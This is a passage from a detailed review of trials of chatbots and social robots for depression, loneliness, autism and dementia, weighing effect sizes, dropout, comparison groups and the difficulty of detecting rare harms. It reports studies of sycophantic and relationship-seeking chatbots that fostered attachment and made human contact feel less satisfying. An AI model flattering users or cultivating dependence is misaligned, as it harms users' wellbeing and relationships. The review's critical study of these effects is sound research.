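- The paper gives two different counts of dropouts, and even on the lower one more than a third of each group skipped the final survey.
- The comparison between ChatGPT and questionnaires was not part of the registered plan.
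- Some participants came from a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company.
- Nobody in psychiatric treatment could take part, and the trial did not require participants to be depressed.

Older, scripted chatbots have produced effects of a similar size. In the first trial of Woebot, college students who used it for two weeks ended up about 0.44 SD less depressed than students who only received information, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. The meta-analysis *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults and found an effect of 0.43 SD, though results varied a lot between trials. Chatbots that retrieve stored replies had the most reliable effect. The effect of generative chatbots may be large, but the estimate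 was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

These trials differ too much in their samples and comparison groups to support a ranking of the technologies. I would not credit their similar results to any one design. Part of the benefit may come from what they all share, such as users setting aside time to think about a problem and expecting that to help.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab trial mentioned earlier enrolled 981 adults, who were not selected for depression. It randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal topic). This made nine groups of about 109 people, who were asked to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

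The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to chat for longer did worse whichever group they were in. An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), linked voice to less loneliness and dependence, but only after adjusting for time spent chatting. The engaging voice increased that time to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 by text. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

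The finding about heavier use has a more basic problem, because nobody assigned people to chat for longer. Heavier use could be linked to loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect. Half the participants might have a bad month, chat for 10 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 2.6 on the trial's four-point scale, while the rest have an ordinary month, chat for 4 minutes a day and finish at 2.0. Loneliness would then appear to rise by 0.1 for each extra daily minute. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't account for a bad month that began later. Heavy use may still do harm, but surveys of heavy users also have difficulty separating cause from effect.

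Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could only compare kinds of use, and its null result does not show that chatbots are harmless. The trial also did not include depression among its four main outcomes.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Participants were paid, and a browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, which also reported more contact with people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Emotional state did not change detectably.

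The benefit was no larger for people who had used AI for more minutes a day, but it was larger for those who had held an account for longer. Some participants went back to asking family for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of emotional conversations, and it doesn't contradict the fall in depressive symptoms that Kuta and colleagues found. The effect was also small, everyone knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

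### Companions and warmer chatbots

Companion chatbots are meant to help with loneliness directly, but the randomised evidence that they do is weak. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) puts the sample at 183 and reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

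*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials that varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to produce five versions whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version about either personal matters or government policy for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

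The relationship-seeking versions improved mood slightly just after a conversation, but the improvement faded over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score based mainly on depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). They did increase attachment. Their users scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness that the week's conversations had ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

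The topic of conversation also had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy. A comparison with a separate group, who had talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that the policy group improved while the personal group did not change. This explanation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

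Kirk and colleagues also counted people who liked the chatbot less as time went on but were sadder each week when the conversations stopped. They treat this pattern as a possible early sign of dependency, and 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. With personal conversations added, it was one more for every 11. These are not cases of addiction, since the method sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell, and even a small change in each rating could put someone in this category.

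There is some evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can make human company seem worse without replacing any of it, at least in the general population. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared people with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

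### Whether depressed or lonely people respond differently

All of these companion results are averages over general samples. Separate estimates for people who were depressed or very lonely when a trial began are hard to find, and the closest evidence concerns other kinds of vulnerability. In the word-game trial, people with a stronger desire for connection attributed more human qualities to the companion, and people who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their relationships. These associations among users do not establish that any group benefited more or was harmed more.

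*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. The researchers checked whether its effect depended on how distressed people were beforehand. The estimate was −0.17 (standard error 0.10), with a 95% interval of roughly −0.37 to 0.03. Because the interval includes zero, the trial leaves open whether initial distress matters. Distress after a breakup is also not the same as depression.

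A trial needs far more participants to measure a difference between subgroups than to measure an average effect with the same precision. Kirk and colleagues could estimate the average effect on emotional health to within 0.05 SD. If a quarter of their participants had been depressed, the difference in effect between that quarter and everyone else would have had a margin of about 0.12 SD, assuming that scores vary equally in both groups. The trial could therefore have missed an effect that was 0.1 SD worse for depressed participants than for the rest. Reducing the margin to 0.05 SD would take about 10,800 participants.

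Dropout can make this harder. In the ChatMind trial, people whose depression interfered more with their lives seemed less likely to complete the final survey, although the evidence was borderline. If that pattern is real, the people who might respond differently are also most often missing from the results.

### What trials of this size can miss

**Acute risk.** The exclusions in the Therabot and ChatMind trials sensibly protect participants, but they leave out many of the people clinicians worry about most. Therabot's staff found that some risk remained despite the exclusions. Chatbot-related deaths and lawsuits involve crises that trials are designed to prevent through careful screening and on-call staff.

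ChatMind's trial ended after three weeks and Therabot's after eight. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, participants chatted for one hour and answered the questionnaires again a week later. Depression often lasts for months and returns after recovery, so none of these trials could show whether a chatbot prevents a relapse or whether reliance on it builds up over a year. Malgaroli (2025) reports a pilot that followed 305 users of a mental health chatbot for up to ten weeks, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any improvement came from the chatbot or from ordinary recovery.

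People on a waiting list know they are missing out on the chatbot, and some may put off looking for other help because treatment is coming. Meanwhile, the chatbot group gets daily attention and a reason to expect improvement. These differences can make the chatbot look better than it would if compared with another activity that took the same time. In the word-game trial, which used such a comparison, the companion showed no advantage in reducing loneliness, though that trial also differed from Therabot's in its participants and purpose. Heinz and colleagues recommend an active comparison for future trials.

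Researchers often don't look for harm systematically. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) found five studies of such apps for people aged 11 to 24, and none had measured harmful effects with a standard method. The largest, a trial of a companion bot on the Chinese app Douyin, analysed data from 657 people and used a waiting list as the comparison group.

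Even careful monitoring would miss most rare harms in trials this small. If a chatbot causes a serious crisis in 1 user in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is 1 − 0.999^*n*. With Therabot's 106 users, that chance is about 10%. A 95% chance would require 2,995 users.

One case would not prove much, because people with depression have crises without chatbots too. To show that the chatbot is responsible, researchers need a higher rate in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

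7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

people, where *p* is the risk without the chatbot and *q* the risk with it. In both comparisons below, the chatbot harms one extra person in 1,000.

| What the trial has to show | Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one case | Not compared | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 chatbot users |
| A rare harm has doubled | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 in each group |
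| A common harm has increased slightly | 50 in 1,000 | 51 in 1,000 | About 750,000 in each group |

The last row is the most troubling for depression, because a chatbot's harm may look just like the illness getting worse. At a rate of one in 1,000, an app with 10 million depressed users would harm 10,000 of them. Only a company with millions of users could run a trial large enough to detect the harm, for example by giving a random half of them a different version of the chatbot and tracking their health with their consent.

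## Experiments with autistic children and adults

Trials with autistic children are much smaller than those with depressed and lonely adults, and most have tested robots. *The use of social robots with children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) reviewed forty studies with an average of ten autistic participants each. In almost all of them, an adult sat with the child and the robot, usually controlling the robot from a laptop. Only two studies let the robot run by itself. The evidence is therefore mostly about robots controlled by an adult, which are very different from a companion app that a child uses alone.

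### From the laboratory to the living room

Early experiments with robots often lasted only minutes and involved five children or fewer. Many children enjoyed the robots, but the effects tended to fade with repetition, as Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues acknowledge in *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018). For their own study, they put an early version of Jibo, a small talking table-top robot, in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. For half an hour a day, the child, a caregiver and the robot played touchscreen games, such as working out how a character in a story felt. The robot needed no operator and adjusted the difficulty to the child's performance.

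The main clinical measure was joint attention, which means sharing a focus with someone else, for example by following their gaze to a toy. A researcher tested it while playing with the child away from the robot. Among the nine children with usable scores, the average rose from 15.7 on the first day with the robot to 20.9 on the last. A month after the robot had gone, the average was 18.2, so about half the gain had disappeared, and the rest was too small to rule out chance. The study had no control group, although scores had not risen in the month before the robot arrived. Caregivers also reported more eye contact and more attempts to communicate, but they knew what the robot was for, which could have biased their reports.

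Later researchers ran larger randomised trials. In the Netherlands, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues tested adding NAO, a humanoid robot about 57 cm tall, to a treatment that uses the child's own interests to encourage communication (*Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, 2021). David, Baxter and colleagues reported two trials with young children (*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*, 2025).

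| Trial | Children | With the robot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues | 73, aged 3–8, with an IQ of at least 70 and some speech | 20 weekly sessions, with the robot present for 15 minutes in 14 of them | The same treatment without a robot, or usual care | No difference in social skills just after treatment; largest gains with the robot three months later |
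| David and colleagues, clinic | 69, average age 4.4 | 12 sessions | Standard therapy | Equivalent outcomes, more engagement |
| David and colleagues, school or home set-up | 63, average age 5.9 | 5 sessions | Standard therapy | Equivalent outcomes |

The late advantage that Physician's Weekly reports from the Dutch trial is hard to interpret. Each child was scheduled to spend a total of three and a half hours with the robot. The benefit appeared only after the sessions had ended, whereas in the American home study the gain shrank after the robot was taken away. With about 25 children in each Dutch group, the Dutch advantage could be due to chance.

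The standard therapy in the clinic trial combined applied behaviour analysis, which rewards desired behaviour, with cognitive behavioural therapy, according to the registry entry, Veeva's *The efficacy of robot enhanced therapy for children with autism spectrum disorders*. Neither of David and colleagues' trials had a group that received no therapy, a limitation noted in The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). Four-year-olds develop quickly, so both groups might have improved without any treatment, even if their results were equivalent. The Star also reports that children in the second trial imitated the robot better than they imitated a person, which is a concern if the aim is to help them interact with people.

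Other comparisons with human-led sessions have had mixed results. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which children improved more with a robot than with a human therapist. But *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* cites a trial of 36 children in which joint attention improved with person-led rhythm games and with usual care, but not with a robot.

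Kouroupa and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials of social skills and found a benefit of 0.35 SD (95% interval 0.09 to 0.61). Across all the outcomes they pooled, the benefit was larger for younger children, and it was clear in clinics but not in homes or schools, where there were few trials. A more recent meta-analysis by Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, is less encouraging. They pooled five trials with 151 autistic children and found an average benefit of 0.45 SD, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, and they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

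These averages are similar, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to trust them. Kim and Jeon used a correction for small numbers of trials, which for five trials multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. This widened their interval, but the usual multiplier would still give a range of about −0.2 to 1.1. The five trials also had different results and measured different things, from scores on a parent questionnaire to counts of gestures. Kim and Jeon's result is the better guide to what a new clinic could expect, and it is compatible with both a large benefit and real harm.

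### Learning about emotions and feeling better

Most of these results concern skills, and a child can gain a skill without feeling any better. Kouroupa and colleagues could pool only two trials with emotional outcomes. The average effect was 0.63 SD, but its interval, from −1.43 to 2.69, is too wide to be useful. Some outcomes in this category are also skills rather than feelings. In one Italian trial, 14 children aged 4 to 8 had sessions with either a robot or a human therapist, and those with the robot became better at recognising and understanding emotions.

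A few of the small studies in the review came closer to measuring feelings. Eight autistic boys aged 12 to 17 attended a robotics camp, each paired with a typically developing boy. Their social anxiety fell, but their social skills did not change significantly. The camp had no control group, and the company of other teenagers could explain the improvement as well as the robot could. In Japan, 11 autistic teenagers spoke at greater length about themselves to a simple robot in a five-minute session. This fits the idea that a simpler partner is easier to talk to, but longer answers are weak evidence that the teenagers felt comfortable.

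The choice of comparison matters here too, because a robot may seem helpful compared with no companion but worse than a pet. Researchers in Portugal twice compared a robot dog with a living one, each time with ten autistic boys aged 6 to 9. Both times, the boys regulated their emotions better with the living dog.

### Fear, withdrawal and what happens when the robot leaves

Some autistic children find robots frightening. *Supporting Autistic Children's Participation in Research Studies* (McGregor, von dem Hagen and colleagues, 2025) lists anxiety about the robot, difficulty tolerating its unpredictable behaviour, and sensory discomfort as possible reasons. It cites a study in which 87.5% of autistic children withdrew. The figure fell to 10.5% when the researchers added a phase for getting to know the robot.

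McGregor and colleagues interviewed 14 parents about how to make a visit comfortable and then invited their children, aged 6 to 11, to meet a NAO robot. Each family received a photo storyboard explaining what would happen. Ten children took part and three chose not to, one on the morning of the visit and two after arriving at the laboratory. Preparation evidently doesn't work for everyone, and children in scheduled therapy sessions may not have the same option to refuse.

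Parents interviewed for *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* described opposite reactions to the robot. One girl had been frightened at the first meeting and still was. Another child adored the robot and "looked for the robot every day", which could reflect simple pleasure or the start of a fixation. Sensory problems can also be specific to one child. Scassellati and colleagues had to set up their robot in a dimmed room for a child who was sensitive to light.

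Trials rarely report such reactions. Only four of the forty studies in Kouroupa and colleagues' review gave any information about adverse events:

- One reported that there had been none.
- In another, three children left the first session in distress, including two from the waiting-list group.
- In a third, one child was too distressed to finish the session with the robot.
- The fourth recorded aggression towards a sibling.

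In the other 36, the researchers may have found nothing to report, or they may not have looked. Small studies can also miss harm, as in the chatbot trials. If a robot badly upset one child in 20, a study of ten children would have a 60% chance of including no such child.

Some studies also leave out the children most likely to react badly. *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* compared a robot with a human instructor, but selected children based on how they had adapted to the robot at a first meeting. Suppose 80 of 100 children enjoy a robot and gain 1 unit of well-being, while the other 20 are frightened and lose 3. The average gain is 0.2. If the frightened children leave before the trial begins, the average gain is 1. Such a trial may still be useful for children who like robots, but a school that bought a robot for a whole class would get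 a different result.

*Adherence and acceptability of a robot-assisted Pivotal Response Treatment protocol* found high adherence to the Dutch treatment, with no differences by age, IQ or severity of autism. This is only partly reassuring. Parents decide whether a five-year-old goes to therapy, so attendance partly measures their commitment.

Even less is known about how children react when a robot is taken away. Scassellati and colleagues tested joint attention a month later but did not report whether any child missed the robot. Their system also allowed only one session a day of up to 30 minutes, which may have limited attachment. Families who buy a robot may have no such limit, and its use may end without a plan, as happened when Moxie, a talking robot for children, was shut down.

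Recording distress properly is not especially difficult. *Using music to assist language learning in autistic children*, a trial that did not involve AI, added a category called "unintended effects", which covered clear distress beyond the child's usual presentation. The researchers relied on parents to recognise this distress, and reported that three sessions had stopped because a child became distressed. Robot trials could use the same method and continue it for a few weeks after the robot is removed.

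### Language-model coaches, communication aids and stories

Language-model tools have been studied for much less time than robots. Noora, a social-skills coach developed at Stanford University, is one of the few to have been tested in a randomised trial. It presents a remark that calls for empathy, then comments on the user's reply. Lynn Koegel and colleagues (2025) assigned autistic people aged 11 to 35, all able to hold a conversation, to four weeks of practice or a waiting list. The Noora group gave more empathetic replies afterwards, including in conversation with a person. The researchers based this result on what participants said, so it is evidence that they learned a skill, but not that they felt closer to anyone or less lonely.

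*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people asked for advice about communication at work. They preferred a chatbot to a human adviser because it was convenient, gave structured answers and had an "earnest" tone. But qualified practitioners thought some of the chatbot's advice could be misleading or harmful, and that it often assumed a neurotypical (non-autistic) point of view. Both judgements could be right, since people can feel helped by bad advice. Chatbots may also change their advice in stereotyped ways when a user discloses autism.

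*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) mentions several other tools. Job coaches generally found an avatar for practising social situations helpful, but had trouble tailoring it to users with different needs. Parents said that a tool for teaching autistic children about traffic signals was easy to use and improved their children's understanding. These opinions are useful for judging practicality, but neither the coaches nor the parents could report directly on the learners' feelings.

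Park and colleagues describe a system that helps minimally verbal autistic children and their parents communicate. In trials in everyday use, it reduced the pressure on parents to lead the conversation and made the interaction more enjoyable for the children. This is encouraging because the tool supports a human relationship instead of substituting for one. However, the trials had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the enjoyment came from the system and how much from extra attention.

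Research on emotional-support tools for autistic users is also at an early stage. Park and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models can help with negative self-talk and expressing emotions. In a controlled trial, researchers would have to compare such a tool with something like a written exercise or a conversation with a friend, and ask users how they felt immediately afterwards and some weeks later.

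Social stories are short accounts, often with pictures, that prepare an autistic child for a situation such as a dental appointment. The storyboard that McGregor and colleagues sent to families had a similar purpose. A generative model could make a story for each child in minutes, but an invented picture might show the wrong room or a dentist who looks nothing like the real one. For a child who relies on the story to know what to expect, a wrong picture could be worse than none. A therapist can check whether a generated story is accurate and suitably worded. Researchers would need to compare it with an ordinary story, and observe or ask the child during the visit, to find out whether it reduces fear.

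### Why results from verbal users don't carry over

Autistic adults who discuss ChatGPT in interviews can type a question, understand the answer and explain whether it helped, but a minimally verbal child may be unable to do any of these. Predictable wording and time to compose a reply are of little use to a child who can't follow the text. A child who doesn't understand the phrase "I missed you" can't take it literally either, and may be affected more by the sound of a device's voice, its lights and its movement.

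*Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children* reports that only children who used language started conversations with or about a robot, and that one child did most of the talking. The children generally treated the robot more like an object than a person. This is evidence against the conjecture that autistic users are especially likely to attribute a mind to a machine. However, the robot made mostly meaningless sounds, and a fluent chatbot might have a different effect.

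*Collaborative Research Project* (Kostrubiec and Kruck, 2020) studied 20 children whom it describes as having low-functioning autism. Sensory rewards from the robot produced more positive reactions than verbal praise from people, and the children with the least severe disabilities benefited most. In contrast, Scassellati and colleagues found that joint attention improved more in children with lower nonverbal ability, perhaps because they had more room to improve. But every child in that study had a nonverbal IQ of at least 70, so the two results concern different ranges of ability. Only 16 of the 40 studies reviewed by Kouroupa and colleagues measured IQ, so it is hard to determine which children benefit most by pooling them.

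Measuring emotional effects is an equally serious problem. A verbal adult can say that a chatbot was comforting, but an observer has to infer a minimally verbal child's feelings from behaviour. McGregor and colleagues partly addressed this by letting children answer by pointing, nodding or shaking their heads, and by using pictures to identify activities they liked or disliked. These methods won't suit every child, but they are better than assuming that a silent child is content.

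### What eye contact and appropriate replies measure

David and colleagues based their finding of greater engagement on smiling and eye contact, according to The Star. Eye contact is an especially disputed measure because many autistic people find it uncomfortable, and some listen better when they look away. A child who learns to look at a therapist may be interested or may be putting up with discomfort to earn a reward, and the two would look much the same on video.

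Autistic critics object that such measures reward children for appearing less autistic. Wohn and colleagues note that hiding autistic traits, known as masking, can seriously damage mental health. A trial could therefore count as an improvement behaviour that later makes a person unhappy. According to the theory of the "double empathy problem", communication between autistic and non-autistic people breaks down on both sides. On this view, a coach that trains only the autistic person to give the expected reply treats a shared difficulty as one person's deficit.

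The theory also gives reason to doubt the scoring. Park and colleagues cite research showing that non-autistic people can struggle to recognise autistic people's facial expressions, so a non-autistic coder might miss enjoyment or distress on a child's face. In 95% of the studies Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed, outcome assessors were not blinded, often because the robot was visible on the video. Parents' ratings have a similar weakness. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes a trial of robot drama sessions in which parents of children who attended rated their children's social difficulties as less severe than parents of children on the waiting list did. The parents presumably knew whether their child had attended.

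Clinicians have serious reasons for teaching joint attention. Scassellati and colleagues regard it as a foundation for conversation and for understanding other people's perspectives, and David and colleagues target it for a similar reason. A child who can draw an adult's attention to a broken toy or a sore ear benefits, however the behaviour looks to observers. The Dutch treatment also taught children to ask for help and to protest. These skills give children more control over what happens to them, and it would be odd to call them masking.

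The defence is much stronger for asking and refusing than for eye contact as a goal in itself. It also depends on early gains in attention eventually leading to easier relationships and a better life, which the robot trials are too short to test. In the randomised trials that Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed, the median follow-up was only ten weeks from the start of the study. Researchers could keep joint attention as an outcome but also record whether the child wanted to continue, whether they were upset later that day, and how they said they felt, using any method of communication they could.

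### Children using ordinary chatbots

There is very little controlled evidence about autistic children who use general-purpose or companion chatbots. The robot trials can't substitute for it, because an adult took part in nearly all of them, while a companion app may be available all night without supervision. Evidence about adults who seek advice from ChatGPT can't substitute for it either, because a ten-year-old may have less experience of friendship and less freedom to find help elsewhere.

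A useful first trial might compare time-limited use of a chatbot with an equally absorbing activity, such as a game, and include children with different levels of speech. Researchers would need to measure mood, sleep, time with other people and distress when access ended, using answers from both the children and their parents. They would also need to record how many children refused to start.

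## Trials of robots and chatbots with people with dementia

Some trials with people with dementia are much larger than any with autistic children, but they too have mostly tested robots. Only eight of the 40 studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed assigned participants at random, and none of the outcomes in those eight had a low risk of bias. The reviewers judged the risk moderate in seven of the other 32 studies, serious in 19 and critical in six. The largest study, with 274 participants, recruited carers, not people with dementia.

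Chan and colleagues think this evidence consistently points towards benefit, including for emotional well-being. But results look less consistent in the studies that measured emotional outcomes in people with dementia.

| System | Participants | Compared with | Emotional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabochan, companion robot | 103 care-home residents | Usual care | No difference in depression; other symptoms worse after the robot's removal |
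| PIO, social robot | 66 people with mild to moderate dementia | Control group | No significant difference in depression |
| NAO, humanoid robot | 52 people with Alzheimer's | Usual care | More smiling, laughing and reaching out during sessions |
| CareCall, telephone service | 80 people with dementia | Their own earlier scores | Less depression |
| MARIO, companion robot (Italy) | 38 people with Alzheimer's | Their own earlier scores | More resilience; less depression in the youngest group |
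| MARIO (Ireland) | 10 nursing-home residents | Their own earlier scores | No significant change in depression or quality of life |
| Eva, therapy robot | 8 people with dementia | Their own earlier scores | Less agitation and fewer delusions |

Depression fell only in studies that compared people with their own earlier scores, which can improve without any treatment. Chan and colleagues group CareCall with the randomised trials in their text but class it as quasi-experimental in their table. The randomised trials of Kabochan and PIO found no clear effect on depression. PIO's users gained 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test, so a robot may help people think more clearly without lifting their mood. The smiles in the NAO trial are evidence that people enjoyed the sessions, but give little indication of how they felt during the rest of the day.

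### Giving residents a robot and taking it away

In *Effects of a Humanoid Companion Robot on Dementia Symptoms and Caregiver Distress*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2020) tested Kabochan, a humanoid robot small enough to carry, in seven care homes in Hong Kong. Residents used it without anyone leading a session. According to the review *The Use of Robotic Technology in the Healthcare of People*, older people mainly cuddled it, talked to it and coaxed it to sleep.

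The trial lasted 32 weeks and included 103 residents, whose average age was 87. All of them had usual care for the first eight weeks. For the next eight weeks, 52 of them had the robot Kabochan. The researchers then took it away for eight weeks and brought it back for the last eight. The other 51 residents had usual care throughout. The main measures were depression, the severity of symptoms such as agitation, and how much those symptoms distressed the carers.

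After the first eight weeks with the robot, carers' distress had fallen compared with the usual-care group, a moderate effect. Eight weeks after the robot was taken away from residents, their symptoms had worsened, a small to moderate effect. Chen and colleagues found no differences in depression, quality of life, cognition or daily functioning.

Chan and colleagues interpret this pattern as symptoms returning after the robot was removed, which would suggest that it had been helping. A benefit that appears with a treatment and disappears without it is harder to attribute to chance. But the early improvement was in carers' distress, while the later deterioration was in residents' symptoms. If those symptoms had barely eased during the robot's stay, their rise afterwards may have been a new harm rather than a return to their earlier level. The trial's abstract also reports no second improvement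 when Kabochan came back.

Another robot study, *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, criticises the trial for not reporting how many robots it used, how they behaved or what residents thought of them. Residents may have missed Kabochan itself or the attention that came with it.

Either way, the result is a reason for caution about products that a company can discontinue. Suppose a resident's symptom score falls by 1 point during eight weeks with a robot, then rises to 2 points above its starting level for four weeks after the robot is removed. The resident has gained nothing overall, but a trial that ended at week eight would look like a success. The resident may also be unable to explain what is wrong. If feelings can outlast memories, as the film studies suggest, losing a robot might unsettle someone who no longer remembers it. Staff could then mistake the change for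 the disease getting worse.

Some residents may become very attached to a robot. In a pilot in Denver, six older people with moderate dementia, depression or both had a talking robot called Ryan for four to six weeks. They used it for more than two hours a day on average, and five of the six asked to keep it longer. A care home considering such a robot should decide beforehand what will replace it, and keep recording symptoms for some weeks after removing it.

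### PARO compared with a soft toy

The robotic seal PARO doesn't hold conversations, so Chan and colleagues' review doesn't cover it. Dementia researchers use PARO more than any other pet robot, and the US Food and Drug Administration has certified it as a medical device, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, enrolled 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to the robotic seal PARO, to a PARO with its robotic features switched off, or to usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. A research assistant handed it over with a standard introduction, left the resident alone with it and returned to collect it. The switched-off PARO was effectively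 a soft toy, so comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the movement and sounds.

Video recordings showed that residents looked at the working robot much more than at the toy (0.61 SD) and talked somewhat more (0.29 SD). But over the ten weeks, PARO did not give significantly more pleasure than the toy. Compared with usual care, residents with PARO showed 0.20 SD more pleasure and 0.12 SD less agitation, both small effects. Staff questionnaires showed no difference in agitation between the three groups, though many staff left them partly or wholly blank. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

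Part of PARO's appeal was its novelty. Its advantage over usual care in residents' pleasure was 0.78 SD in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the last session, the advantage had gone. Unlike residents who lost Kabochan, those who lost PARO did not get measurably worse than residents in usual care, perhaps because they had spent only 45 minutes a week with it.

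Residents with PARO also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5 (0.20 and 0.26 SD). The videos showed that this anger came from a small number of people. They became angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or the assistant had taken it away. Staff could avoid some of these problems by choosing a better moment, but someone still has to take the robot away at the end of every session.

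*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of randomised robot trials, including trials of Kabochan and PARO. The 15 papers it draws on cover 705 people and come from only nine trials.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Average effect of robots | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 4 | 0.36 SD lower | 0.17 to 0.56 lower |
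| Anxiety | 2 | 1.9 points lower | 0.7 to 3.1 lower |
| Depression | 5 | 0.20 SD lower | 0.54 lower to 0.15 higher |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms overall | 5 | 0.09 SD lower | 0.35 lower to 0.16 higher |
| Quality of life | 3 | 0.05 SD better | 0.30 worse to 0.41 better |

The evidence is best for agitation, where the four studies had very similar results. The anxiety result comes from 102 people. For depression, the interval includes both a useful benefit and a slight harm, and results varied between trials. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer programmes may work better, because depression fell by 0.68 SD in the longer trials and not at all in the shorter ones. But no trial randomly assigned residents to longer or shorter programmes, and the trials differed in other ways. PARO's novelty faded, which is a reason to expect longer programmes to work less well, at least for pleasure.

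### Companions built on language models

Research on language-model companions for people with dementia is still mostly about whether people will use them. *Development and Initial Testing of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Virtual Reality Companion* (Sheehy, Bouchard and colleagues, 2024) describes Kiera, a virtual young woman who sits on a sofa and invites the user to reminisce. Residents of long-term care homes in Ottawa saw and heard her through a headset.

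The first version asked scripted questions and chose from scripted replies. Ten residents tried it, for an average of less than three minutes. Kiera confused one of them, and four didn't converse at all. Some refused the headset or tried to take it off, and others couldn't or wouldn't speak to the character. But three residents said the visit had improved their day.

For the second version, the researchers used GPT-3.5 and instructed it to act as a friendly nurse. Ten new residents tried it. Some had long and intimate conversations, one lasting almost 54 minutes, and six said they would talk to Kiera again. Many found the headset heavy, but none complained of motion sickness.

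Chan and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold increase in average session length, from 2 minutes 48 seconds to 53 minutes 50 seconds, but in Sheehy and colleagues' report the first figure is an average and the second is the longest single session. The second test was also limited to people with mild cognitive impairment or mild to moderate dementia, because they could converse more fluently, whereas the first was open to people with dementia of any severity. The better software probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. Neither test measured loneliness or depression.

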